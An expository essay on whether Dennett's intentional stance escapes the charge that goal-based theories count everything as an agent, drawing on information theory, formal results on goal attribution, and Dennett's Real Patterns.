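# Does the intentional stance's predictive payoff answer the charge that agency is everywhere?

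## What does it mean to call a theory of agency too liberal?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens with a general definition: an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. The standard view in philosophy ties action to intention, so that a person acts when what she does results from what she believes and wants. Biologists and researchers in artificial intelligence often need a looser definition because they want to apply the word to cells, animals and machines that may or may not have intentions. Many of them count any system that steers outcomes towards a goal as an agent.

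It is hard to stop a criterion like that from counting too many things as agents. A bacterium passes because it steers towards food, and a thermostat passes because it steers a room towards 20 degrees. The wording doesn't clearly exclude even a falling stone, which reaches the ground by a very direct route. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stricter list, on which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its actions to that goal. The goal requirement still causes trouble. A broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". A rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everybody who looks that it is a rock. These descriptions are trivial, since each fits only because somebody chose the goal to match whatever the system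 does.

### Block's complaint

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block used the word "liberalism" for the fault of "ascribing mental properties to things that do not in fact have them". He first attributed the complaint to functionalists criticising behaviourists. A behaviourist identifies wanting something with a set of facts about what a system does on receiving each input. A functionalist also requires internal states that stand in the right causal relations to one another and to the inputs and outputs. Functionalists conclude that behaviourism is too liberal because some possible systems would pass the behaviourist's test but fail theirs.

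Block then argued that functionalism has the same fault. One of his illustrations is a drinks machine that sells a Coke for a dime. If it receives a nickel, it moves from its resting state to a second state, in which another nickel is enough. One could label the first state "wants a dime" and the second "wants a nickel", but Block says at once that no functionalist believes the machine has wants, since the serious theory concerns a far larger table of states. But a larger table may not help. He imagines a body that looks human, with a crowd of little men inside the head. Each presses a certain button if a certain light comes on while a certain card is on the wall. Together they carry out the whole table that describes a living person, so if the right table is enough for a mind, this body has one.

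The opposite fault is chauvinism, which is denying mental properties to things that have them. Block's example is the theory that pain is a state of the brain, which denies pain to any creature that feels it without having a brain. He held that no version of functionalism avoids both faults, because each change that fixes liberalism makes the theory chauvinist.

His paper is about minds, but the same complaint applies to theories of agency. Agency liberalism is the fault, or the deliberate position, of counting too many systems as agents. A theory of agency can also be chauvinist and count too few. *Biological Agency*, a paper on the subjective foundations of agency, reserves the word "agent" for conscious organisms that strive to make their situation more to their liking. This excludes thermostats and computers, but also mosquitoes. Anyone who wants to include mosquitoes has to loosen the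 definition without also including stones.

### Two charges

Calling a theory of agency too liberal can mean that it counts everything as an agent. If it does, we learn nothing about a system by learning that it is an agent, because no system could have failed the test. Someone who accepts that thermostats are agents could still make this objection.

Critics who call a theory of agency too liberal can also mean only that many simple things qualify, which is a much weaker complaint. Chemists class diamond and soot as the same element, which is surprising but harmless. Surprise becomes an objection only if the critic already knows that the simple things are not agents, as the words "in fact" in Block's definition require. Most people would trust their judgment that a machine playing a recorded "ouch" is not in pain, but judgments about agency differ. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor,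 timorl and Virgo, 2025) notes that some authors class thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others reply that such devices only behave as if they were.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett's predictive reply answers the charge that everything qualifies. Roughly, a goal description counts only where it predicts behaviour better, or with less effort, than a description without goals. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) asks whether his own definition leaves out "any objects at all". He rules out the lectern in his lecture room because attributing beliefs and desires to it would not help him predict anything he could not already predict. He mostly accepts the other charge. He finds a long slope of increasing complexity between the thermostat and the human being, with "no magic moment".

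Some biologists now hold the same combination of views. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, count a home thermostat as an agent and say that an agent need not be conscious or, to any significant degree, alive. They are deliberately liberal about simple things, but they don't want everything to count as an agent, and they insist that we apply mental vocabulary to a system only if that vocabulary proves useful in experiments. Whether this position is stable depends on what "useful" or "better" means, and so on how different ways of predicting compare.

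### One chess computer, predicted three ways

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three such ways, which he called stances, and illustrated all of them with a chess-playing computer. Suppose the computer's human opponent has left a knight open to capture and wants to know whether the computer will take it.

From the physical stance, the opponent predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of physics. She would trace the electrical effects of her last move through the circuits until the machine printed its answer. Dennett thought this possible in principle but absurd in practice, because there are too many relevant variables for any calculator to handle. But she can foresee a breakdown only from the physical stance, for instance that the machine will print nothing because it is full of flood water.

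From the design stance, she predicts the reply from what the parts are built to do (for other systems, what they have evolved or learned to do). She works through the program's instructions for the present position. She can do this coarsely, treating the program as a generator of strategies and a tester of consequences, or finely, down to single transistors and switches. Either way, she can ignore what the switches are made of. Her prediction fails if a part breaks. By 1971, Dennett thought, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

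Finally, she can take the intentional stance and treat the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. She assumes that it wants checkmate and, along the way, wants to win pieces and defend its own. She also assumes that it must follow the rules and has information about where the pieces stand, and perhaps about how far ahead she can see. She then asks what move would be best for such a player. If taking the knight would lose a rook some moves later, she predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone. She is now assuming that the machine is well designed as well as working, so she can make a mistake that someone reading the program would avoid. For example, a program that looks only two moves ahead may take the knight and lose the rook.

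Even when the intentional stance works, it seldom predicts exactly which move a chess player will make. Dennett estimated that a typical position has very many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen worth considering. Narrowing the options this way is useful, but how useful depends on the unit used to measure it.

### Bits, code length and logarithmic loss

Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and someone wants to send a friend the record of 1,000 tosses in bits (zeros and ones). The obvious code, 0 for heads and 1 for tails, takes 1,000 bits. A sender who knows the bias can use fewer by coding the tosses in pairs. Two heads turn up 81 per cent of the time, so that pair gets the short codeword 0. Heads-then-tails (9 per cent) gets 10, tails-then-heads (9 per cent) gets 110, and two tails (1 per cent) gets 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the friend can always tell where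 one stops. The average is 1.29 bits a pair, or about 645 bits for the record.

Codes are linked to prediction because short codewords are scarce. Once 0 stands for two heads, every other codeword has to begin with 1, so that one digit uses up half the available space. A codeword of *L* bits uses up a share of 2^(−*L*) of that space. Messages are shortest on average when each outcome's share equals its probability *p*, which means a codeword of log₂(1/*p*) bits. For this coin that is 0.15 bits for a head and 3.32 for a tail. A single toss can't be sent in 0.15 bits, but codes for longer blocks of tosses can bring the average as close as one likes to the implied 0.469 bits a toss, or 469 bits for the record. The code length of data under a given description is the number of bits it takes to transmit the data under that description.

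The sender may be wrong about the coin, of course. Any forecast yields a code, and a bad forecast yields a long one:

| Forecast chance of heads | Bits for a head | Bits for a tail | Average bits per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 3.00 |

The correct forecast gives the shortest code on average, whatever the coin's bias. The forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.99 is closer to the truth than the one who gives it 0.7, but the first forecaster's code is slightly longer on average because each tail adds so much to its length.

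Logarithmic loss is the same quantity, described in terms of forecasts. For each event, the forecaster's penalty is log(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability she gave to what then happened. Her penalties over a record add up to the record's code length under her forecasts, so predicting better in this sense means compressing further. Many researchers use the natural logarithm instead of the logarithm to base 2, which changes only the unit, from bits to nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so the coin's 0.469 bits per toss is 0.325 nats.

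But the friend has to know the forecast too, and sending it takes bits. "Heads, nine times in ten" takes few bits to send. A list of all 1,000 tosses is a perfect forecast, with a loss of zero, but the sender must then transmit the whole list. A goal of the form "do exactly what the record shows" has the same defect, because the sender must also transmit the record.

Now the chess position can have a price. Say the computer has 30 legal moves. An opponent who knows only the rules gives each the same probability and pays 4.91 bits to learn which one it plays. An opponent who takes the intentional stance finds six sensible moves, divides 95 per cent of her probability among them and spreads the remaining 5 per cent over the other 24. If the computer does play a sensible move 95 per cent of the time, and has no favourites within either group, she pays 2.97 bits on average. She saves almost 2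 bits a move, about 77 over a game of 40 such moves. (The figures are invented; the arithmetic is general.)

The player's saving is an example of predictive payoff, which is what the intentional description gains in accuracy, brevity or computing time over a rival description. The payoff can't be measured until the rival is named. Here the rival is knowledge of the rules alone. Compared with an opponent who can run a copy of the program, and so knows each move for certain, she gains nothing in accuracy, and any payoff has to come from brevity or computing time.

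### Policies and utility functions

Logarithmic loss applies to probabilities, so we need two further concepts to derive probabilities from a list of beliefs and goals.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A thermostat's policy might be to switch the boiler on with probability 1 below 20 degrees and off with probability 1 otherwise. A chess computer's policy gives a probability to every legal move in every position. McGregor and colleagues use a version in which the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, including sequences it has never received. Having a policy is not a sign of agency, since even the biased coin has one, which gives heads with probability 0.9 in every situation.

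A utility function represents a goal by giving each outcome a numerical score. For chess, it could be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. For the thermostat, it could be minus the number of degrees between the room's temperature and 20. A utility function alone doesn't predict behaviour, because it scores outcomes rather than actions. The observer also needs the agent's beliefs, which give the probability of each outcome for each action. An action's expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' scores, each multiplied by its probability given that action. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

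Suppose the computer scores moves by the usual piece values, 3 for a knight and 5 for a rook, and that a quiet move scores 0. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to losing its rook after capturing the knight, the capture scores 3 − 0.9 × 5 = −1.5, and it does not take the knight. If it assigns a probability of only 0.5, the capture scores +0.5, and it takes the knight. The computer has the same goal in both cases but makes different moves, so an observer cannot infer the goal from the move alone.

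A perfectly rational agent plays the best move with probability 1, unless there is a tie. If a goal description predicts the computer's moves on that assumption, its loss is log(1/0), which is infinite, the first time the computer plays an inferior move, and it does worse than a prediction based only on the rules. Dennett also starts from perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. To score a goal description in bits, we have to turn that revision into a rule for how much probability inferior moves receive, and the size of the predictive payoff will depend partly on that rule.

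## Can any system at all be described as pursuing a goal?

The opponent who took the intentional stance towards the chess computer assumed that it wanted to win and knew where the pieces stood. Suppose an observer may instead attribute any beliefs and any goal to a system, however strange, provided that the system's actual behaviour would be the best way to achieve the goal if the beliefs were true. McGregor and colleagues proved, in a simple mathematical setting, that she can do this for every system.

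### Imagined worlds

In their setting, at each time step the system produces one output from a finite list and receives one input from another finite list. Its next output can depend only on chance and on what has happened so far. They ignore the mechanism inside the system and work only with its policy.

The observer then imagines a world that takes the system's outputs, returns inputs, and may emit a success signal at each step. McGregor and colleagues call such a world a teleo-environment. The system never receives the success signal, which the observer uses only to specify a goal. The goal is always for success to happen at least once, and a policy is optimal in an imagined world if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving this.

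An imagined world therefore represents beliefs and a goal together. For a mouse in a maze, it might specify where the walls are and emit the success signal when the mouse reaches some cheese. If the mouse's policy is optimal in that world, the observer may treat the mouse as believing that the maze has that layout and as wanting the cheese. The real maze may be different. For example, a mouse that runs straight into an empty dead end acts optimally in a world where the cheese is there. Any account of belief has to allow for such mistakes, but letting the imagined world differ from the real one also allows trivial descriptions.

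### Goals that every behaviour serves

The simplest way to describe any system as pursuing a goal is to assume a world in which it never succeeds, whatever it does. McGregor and colleagues call this the "doom" environment. Every policy there has a success probability of 0, so all policies are optimal, including those of a rock and a chess grandmaster. The same is true in a world that always emits the success signal at the first step, since every policy then succeeds with probability 1.

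Researchers in machine learning had met the same problem earlier. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise its total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, whatever happens, and each step's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. Every policy then earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so every policy is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used the term "degeneracy" for the general problem that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal, even when the observer knows the whole policy. They suggested choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy as far as possible from inferior ones.

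A constant reward doesn't distinguish between policies, so their rule excludes it. Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the environment as given and infers only the reward. But if the observer can also invent the environment, they can construct a goal that distinguishes one policy from all the others and is still trivial.

### Goals that only one behaviour serves

A goal that every policy serves equally well doesn't help predict what a system will do. If the system's policy is the only optimal one in some world, an observer can work out its behaviour from that world alone. McGregor and colleagues say that such a world specifies the policy. In a companion paper of proofs, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), they show that some world specifies a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness.

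The biased coin is never the only optimal policy, because tossing it amounts to choosing at random between two other policies. One lands heads on the first toss and the other lands tails, and both behave like the ordinary coin afterwards. The coin follows the heads-first policy nine times in ten, so in any imagined world its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs. If the heads-first policy succeeds with probability 0.8 and the tails-first policy with probability 0.6, the coin succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, and starting with heads is better. If the two policies succeed equally often, all three tie. The same argument applies to any policy that involves chance at any point.

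For a deterministic policy, the observer can always build a world that specifies it:

1. She writes down what the system does in every situation.
2. She imagines a world that sends the system random inputs, so that every input is possible at every step.
3. As long as the system has done what she wrote down, the world emits the success signal with probability ¾ at each step.
4. If the system ever does anything else, the world turns into the doom environment, and success never comes again.

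The actual policy never departs from the list. Its chance of not having succeeded after *n* steps is (¼)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of departing from the list before it succeeds. If it does, it can never succeed, so its probability of success is below 1.

The figure of ¾ is arbitrary, but it can't be 1. If success were certain by some step, nothing the system did later would matter, and many policies would do equally well. The inputs are random for a similar reason. If some input never arrived, a system that would have responded to it differently would do just as well.

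### A clock that wants to tick

Each second, a wall clock can either advance its second hand or leave it where it is, and the room is either light or dark. The clock always advances the hand, whatever the light. Following the recipe, the observer imagines a world in which light and dark alternate at random. In this world, success has a ¾ chance of arriving each second as long as the clock has never missed a tick, but becomes impossible after one missed tick.

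In this world the clock's behaviour is perfectly rational. The chance that it has had no success after ten seconds is about one in a million. A clock that never moves gets only one chance, because the first signal comes at the same time as the first tick, so it succeeds with probability 0.75. A clock that misses only its fourth tick has had four chances and succeeds with probability 255/256, or about 0.996. Missing a late tick lowers the chance of success only slightly, but that is enough to make the actual clock's behaviour the only optimal policy. So we can say that the clock ticks because it believes that it must tick or lose everything.

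The observer could do the same for a stone, or for a stopped clock by writing "leave the hand where it is" at step 1. The recipe always works because she copies the system's behaviour into the goal. She therefore has to know what the system does before she can state its goal, so she can't use the goal to find out what the system does.

A more natural world specifies the same clock. Suppose the clock starts at the right time, a passer-by will look at it once, at a random second, and the clock succeeds if she reads the right time. A clock that misses a tick might be wrong at that second, so the clock that never misses is again the only optimal one. Most people would prefer this description, in which the clock's purpose is to show the time. But the framework permits both descriptions equally, and both predict the same ticks.

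Determinism is not the mark of an agent either. Some goal specifies the behaviour of a stone that never moves, but no goal specifies the behaviour of a real clock, which occasionally misses a tick by chance, or of a person who sometimes hesitates at random.

### The authors' verdict

McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If being an agent means acting optimally for some goal, and any goal is allowed, then every possible behaviour counts as an agent's, so an observer can't test for agency by watching a system, however long they watch. Requiring the goal to specify the behaviour doesn't help, since the observer then learns only whether the system is deterministic. McGregor and colleagues don't find the theorem mathematically surprising, but they regard it as a challenge to Bayesian methods for telling agents from other systems by their behaviour.

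The challenge is serious for a method that puts no limits on goals, but less so for one that starts with a short list of goals or gives elaborate goals a low prior probability, because the theorem depends on the observer's freedom to invent a world for each system. Such a method relies on its restriction to avoid attributing goals to every system, so the restriction needs its own defence.

This freedom in assigning goals is greater than the one economists accept, though a critic might equate the two. Decision theorists' "representation theorems" show that anyone whose preferences meet certain formal conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, and the utilities are not unique. However, those theorems start from known preferences, and the different representations of one person are related in simple ways. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour, which does not settle the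 goal, as with the knight capture. Their alternative descriptions of one system can have nothing in common, as when one describes a clock as fearing that it will lose everything and another describes it as showing the time.

They admit that they can't yet rank these descriptions. They say they are still missing a crucial component, Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that it will "rarely if ever be fruitful" to explain a real agent by the belief that it must act exactly as it does. Nothing in their mathematics yet supports this judgment about explanation.

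They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, which means judging a system against others with the same limits, such as a limited memory. Their example is an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits, who wants the second exit but can't remember whether she has passed any. She fails if she always turns off or always drives on. If she drives on with probability *p* at each exit, she succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½. Among drivers without memory, tossing a fair coin at each exit is the only optimal policy, so here a goal does specify behaviour that involves chance. This shows that limits change which policies a goal can specify, but it doesn't yet give the observer a reason to prefer one goal to another.

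### Reading beliefs off internal states

The observer might try to exclude trivial descriptions by demanding that the attributed beliefs change sensibly as evidence comes in. For policies, this demand excludes nothing. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal in an imagined world, then after any step it is still optimal in the same world updated by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. The update has one peculiarity, which is that it also assumes that success has not yet come. If success has come, nothing the system does matters any more, so it can safely act as if it hasn't. The clock's fear of losing everything passes this test at every tick. (The absent-minded driver fails it, because without a memory she has nothing to update.)

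Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) applies a stricter version of the demand to the system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent collects rewards in a world whose true state it can't see directly. Biehl and Virgo consider a machine whose internal states each produce a fixed output. The observer reads each internal state as a belief that assigns a probability to each hidden state of an imagined world. Her reading must pass two tests. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. Each state's output must also be the best action for the attributed goal, given that state's belief.

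Their example uses a decision problem that Sondik published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It produces output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. The imagined world has two hidden states, and the observer reads the number as the probability that this world is in state 1. Suppose the number is 0, which the observer reads as certainty that the world is in state 2. The machine produces output 1, which moves the world from state 2 to state 1 half the time. Input 1 then arrives with probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. If it arrives, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25. The machine's own rule, which uses no probabilities, also moves the number from 0 to 0.25. The machine's rule and Bayes' rule have to agree in this way for every number and every input that the imagined world allows.

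Some systems cannot be described as pursuing a goal under this definition. One example is a machine that, whatever input it receives, moves at random to a state that outputs "heads" or a state that outputs "tails". Bayes' rule gives one new belief for each input, so both states must represent the same belief. The definition allows only one output per belief, but the machine has two. The machine therefore has no consistent interpretation, even though its behaviour, that of a tossed coin, is optimal in the doom environment.

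A deterministic machine always passes, however, if the observer copies again. She imagines a hidden world that goes through the same states as the machine in response to the same inputs, and interprets each internal state as certainty that the world is in the matching state. The goal she attributes to the machine gives a reward of 1 whenever it produces the output it actually produces in that state. For the wall clock, the hidden world is a second clock, and the wall clock believes that it is three o'clock and wants to show three o'clock, which is a sensible description of a clock. For a clock that stopped at ten past four, the same method gives a world in which it is always ten past four.

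Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so they would not count the stopped clock's mistake against it. Requiring correct beliefs would exclude the stopped clock, but also the mouse in the dead end. They present their test as an alternative to Dennett's predictive one. We can predict that a stopped clock will still show ten past four tomorrow without knowing what it believes.

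## Why did Dennett hold that only some of these descriptions count?

In *True Believers*, Dennett considers the lectern in the room where he is speaking. One could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. If this successful prediction is enough to give the lectern beliefs, he says, then anything at all has them.

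Dennett disqualifies the lectern because describing it as having goals gives nobody new predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we "tailored the beliefs and desires to fit". The clock that fears losing everything fails for the same reason, since the observer wrote down its ticks before she attributed the fear to it. But describing a chess computer's goals helps her narrow down a move she doesn't yet know.

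Dennett never set out his reply step by step, but we can assemble it from *True Believers* and a paper he published ten years later:

1. An observer can find beliefs and a goal that make any system's behaviour rational.
2. She is free to describe a system this way or not, but whether the description predicts its behaviour is an objective fact.
3. A goal description counts only if it gives her predictions that she would not have had without it.
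4. Goal descriptions of people, many animals and some machines pass this test. A goal description of a lectern fails it.
5. Where a goal description passes, there is a real pattern in the behaviour, meaning a regularity that lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing them item by item.
6. A system has beliefs and goals if goal descriptions predict its behaviour reliably and in quantity. Nothing more is needed.

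So some systems have beliefs and goals, and others don't.

Dennett needed premise 1 to hold only for the lectern, but McGregor and colleagues have since proved it for every system in their setting. Premises 2 to 4 are enough to exclude the lectern. Premise 6 is a much stronger claim, since someone could agree that it is useful to describe a chess computer as having goals and still deny that the computer wants anything. Dennett holds that a system the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

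### Choosing the beliefs before the behaviour

Premise 3 would exclude little if the observer could choose the system's beliefs and goals after watching it. Under Dennett's method, she must choose them beforehand, by rule. She gives the system the beliefs it ought to have, roughly the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. She also gives it the desires it ought to have, starting, for people, with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.

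The observer may attribute false beliefs too, but each one needs a history made up mainly of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool rightly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The observer may say that a mouse running into an empty dead end believes there is cheese in it, if the mouse found some there yesterday. Nothing in the wall clock's history could have given it the belief that one missed tick brings ruin. The rules therefore give the observer a reason to reject the clock's fear, which the mathematics of McGregor and colleagues did not. But they are vague, because Dennett offers no procedure for deciding what a clam ought to believe.

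Dennett also lets many things pass. He says the strategy works on clams and on apple trees, describing some varieties of apple as more cautious than others about concluding that it is spring. He says it even works on lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, so you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path. Dennett suspects that some of these attributions are metaphors or outright frauds, but he insists that the strategy works on such things at least a little, so his account can exclude the lectern and still include lightning.

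Premise 3 also seems to make agency depend on the observer. An engineer who understands a thermostat gains nothing by attributing beliefs to it, while someone baffled by machinery may gain a lot. Dennett agrees that it would be intolerable if the thermostat were a believer for one and not the other. He replies with premise 2, that the intentional stance succeeds equally well whoever adopts it. But this reply can't be complete, because the lectern's description succeeds objectively too. The lectern fails because its description adds nothing to what we already have, and what a description adds is objective only once we fix what we are comparing it with. Dennett needed an account of what is there in the behaviour for every observer, including one who could compute all the physics.

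### Nine hundred dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) began with a simpler case than behaviour. He printed six small pictures, or frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, producing five black squares, a pattern he called "bar code". The program then added varying amounts of random noise. Frame D is almost perfect, frames A and C have 25 per cent noise, and in frame F the noise has destroyed the squares completely.

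One way to send a frame to a friend is to give the colour of each dot in order. This description, the bit map, takes 900 bits. A shorter description of frame D is "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white" and then a short list of exceptions. Dennett takes his test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who counts a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. By this test, a frame has a pattern if some description of it is shorter than its bit map.

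Suppose that 25 per cent noise means one dot in four has the wrong colour, which makes 225 exceptions. If the sender lists them by number, each takes about 10 bits, because numbers up to 900 need up to ten binary digits. The list takes 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. She should instead go through the frame in order and mark each dot as right or wrong. The marks are like tosses of a biased coin, so she can code them in pairs as before. This takes about 759 bits, and the best possible code needs about 730.

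| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 40% | 874 | 26 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

At 50 per cent noise, knowing the bar code doesn't help the friend guess the colour of any dot. Dennett concluded that a sender who mentions the bar code in describing frame F uses slightly more than 900 bits. He knew that the program had started from the same black squares, but he denied that F contains a pattern nobody can discern. He thought a pattern is by definition something an observer could in principle recognise.

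The sender also has to send the sentence about rows of ninety. At eight bits a character, its 51 characters take 408 bits, which is more than the 170 she saves on frame A. She could use a terser code. But Dennett treats each frame as a window on a much larger body of data, and she has to state the pattern only once. With 25 per cent noise, it saves about 0.19 bits on every dot, so even the English sentence produces a net saving during the third frame. A goal description may likewise save bits overall only if the record is long enough.

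Dennett also rules out a cheat in which the sender and her friend agree to call the frames A to F, so that she can send a single letter. This fails because a general scheme would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and those names would be as long as the bit maps. An observer who copies a system's behaviour into its goal is using the same cheat.

Patterns can exist without anyone noticing them. If we cut the dots of frame B into groups of four and write each group as a single character, we can no longer see the squares, although the data are the same. Dennett therefore counts a pattern as real if a shorter description of the data exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". This makes premise 5 objective, because our senses and interests affect which patterns we notice but not which descriptions are shorter.

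### Two bettors who both get rich

Dennett next imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones relies on the bar code and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found a regularity in part of what Jones calls noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown tells Jones that the bar code is a mere appearance. Jones replies that Brown works hard for each prediction, and that if the bar code were an illusion, Jones would be broke.

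Jones could be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that he errs once in three bets and that each man stakes a dollar a bet at even odds. Jones gains 33 cents a bet on average and Brown gains 90, but Jones earns more if he can place three bets while Brown works out one. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real and that the choice between them is practical. Engineers make a similar choice when they use Newton's mechanics, which is less accurate than Einstein's but much easier to calculate with.

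Brown's pattern includes Jones's and adds to it, so their descriptions are easy to reconcile. Dennett therefore has them disagree about a person, Ella. They give different accounts of her beliefs and desires, and both accounts predict her behavior well over the years. But they disagree in a few crucial cases, such as when Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown turns out to be right, Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which account gave her real beliefs.

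So there may be no single right description, but not every description is acceptable. Dennett says that an observer can refute particular attributions by forcing their defenders into absurdity. His example is someone who insists that a woman didn't believe the gun was loaded, since she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates, and that this fantasy occurred to her because of something else again. Each excuse is like another exception that must be sent when describing the dot frames. Premise 3 still holds if two good accounts are tied. Premise 6 becomes less definite, because Ella believes whatever the most predictive account attributes to her, and two accounts may tie as most predictive.

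In 1981 Dennett had thought such ties between interpretations practically negligible for people. He borrowed a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The more enciphered text we have, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings will both make sense of it. A thermostat's behavior is like a very short text. If we connect the same device to a water tank, the state we called "believing that the room is too cold" could equally well be called a belief about the water level.

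### A chess player made of cells

Dot frames are static, so Dennett turned to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It is played on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and otherwise it is off. For example, a horizontal line of three on cells becomes a vertical line and then a horizontal one again, for ever. The two end cells go off because each has only one neighbour on, and the cells above and below the middle come on because each has three.

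An observer who takes the physical stance applies this rule to every cell. She can see the whole grid, and her predictions are perfect.

She can also take the design stance and treat certain groups of cells as objects. A glider is a group of five cells that crosses the grid diagonally, and an eater is a group that destroys a glider in four ticks and then repairs itself. If the observer sees a glider heading for an eater, she can predict the outcome without computing any cells, although she may be wrong if stray debris interferes. People have shown how to assemble such objects into a universal computer, which can run any program, including one that plays chess. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-copying pattern containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across at a millimetre per cell. If the observer recognises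 the computer, she can ignore the gliders too and follow its symbols and internal states.

Finally, she can take the intentional stance and ask what move White should play. Once she has a scheme for matching streams of gliders to moves, she can predict that the next stream will be the one that stands for "rook takes queen". She may be wrong, because the program may play badly or debris may break the machine. But she avoids having to follow what Dennett estimates as a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. That is roughly 10¹⁸ updates, which would take about thirty years at a billion a second.

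The observer in this world can see everything there is, so the chess player's goals belong to a pattern in what the cells do, not to extra objects hidden behind them. The scheme also removes the lectern's defect, because it commits the observer to predictions about gliders that have not yet appeared. According to Geometry Matters, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse adds that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it needs. Dennett stipulates that the chess player is there and does not explain, in this example, how anyone would discover it. He admits that the cells would mean little to someone who had no idea that such a configuration could exist.

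### Ross's two conditions

The philosopher Don Ross turned these remarks into a definition in 2000. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, quotes it in full. For Ross, a pattern is real if it meets two conditions:

1. It is "projectible" from at least one physically possible point of view, which means that someone there could use it to predict beyond the data in which she found it.
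2. It encodes information about some structure of events more efficiently than the bit map does. In addition, from at least one of those points of view, some aspect of the structure can't be tracked without it.

The lectern shows why Ross needs the last clause. "It wants to stay where it is" is projectible, because the lectern will be there tomorrow, and it is much shorter than a minute-by-minute record of where the lectern has been. If a goal description only had to beat the bit map, the lectern would have a goal. The description fails because we can track everything about the lectern's movements by saying that it stays put, without mentioning wants. Premise 3 therefore needs a comparison with the best plain description of the same behaviour, not just with the bit map. Ross's clause also deals with the engineer and the thermostat, because one point of view is enough, so a pattern doesn't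 stop being real when some better-informed person can do without it.

Champagne uses the definition against Paul Churchland, a philosopher who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs. On Champagne's reading, Churchland objects to any description that tolerates noise, however much effort it saves. Champagne replies that no science could meet this standard. Astronomers compress the planets' positions into Newton's laws, leaving out many details, instead of treating a complete record of those positions as knowledge.

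A more recent critic, McAllister (2026), accepts in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that we need patterns but denies that we can sort them into real and nonreal. He argues that any set of data is the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder. The record 5, 7, 6, 8 is the pattern 5, 5, 5, 5 plus the remainder 0, 2, 1, 3. It is also the pattern 1, 2, 3, 4 plus the remainder 4, 5, 3, 4. If one pattern fits new data as well as it fitted the old and another fits them worse, he thinks we have learned only that the second comes with more noise than we thought. He does not trust brevity as a test either, because the pattern that compresses one record best may not do so for another record where different causes supply the noise. He concludes that every pattern in the data is real.

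McAllister argues well against treating a short description as proof that one distinct cause lies behind it. His argument doesn't damage premise 3, because the rise in noise that he regards as a minor correction ruins a bettor who relied on that pattern. But his point about brevity does mean that a goal description has a payoff only over a particular record, and may lose it when the system's surroundings change.

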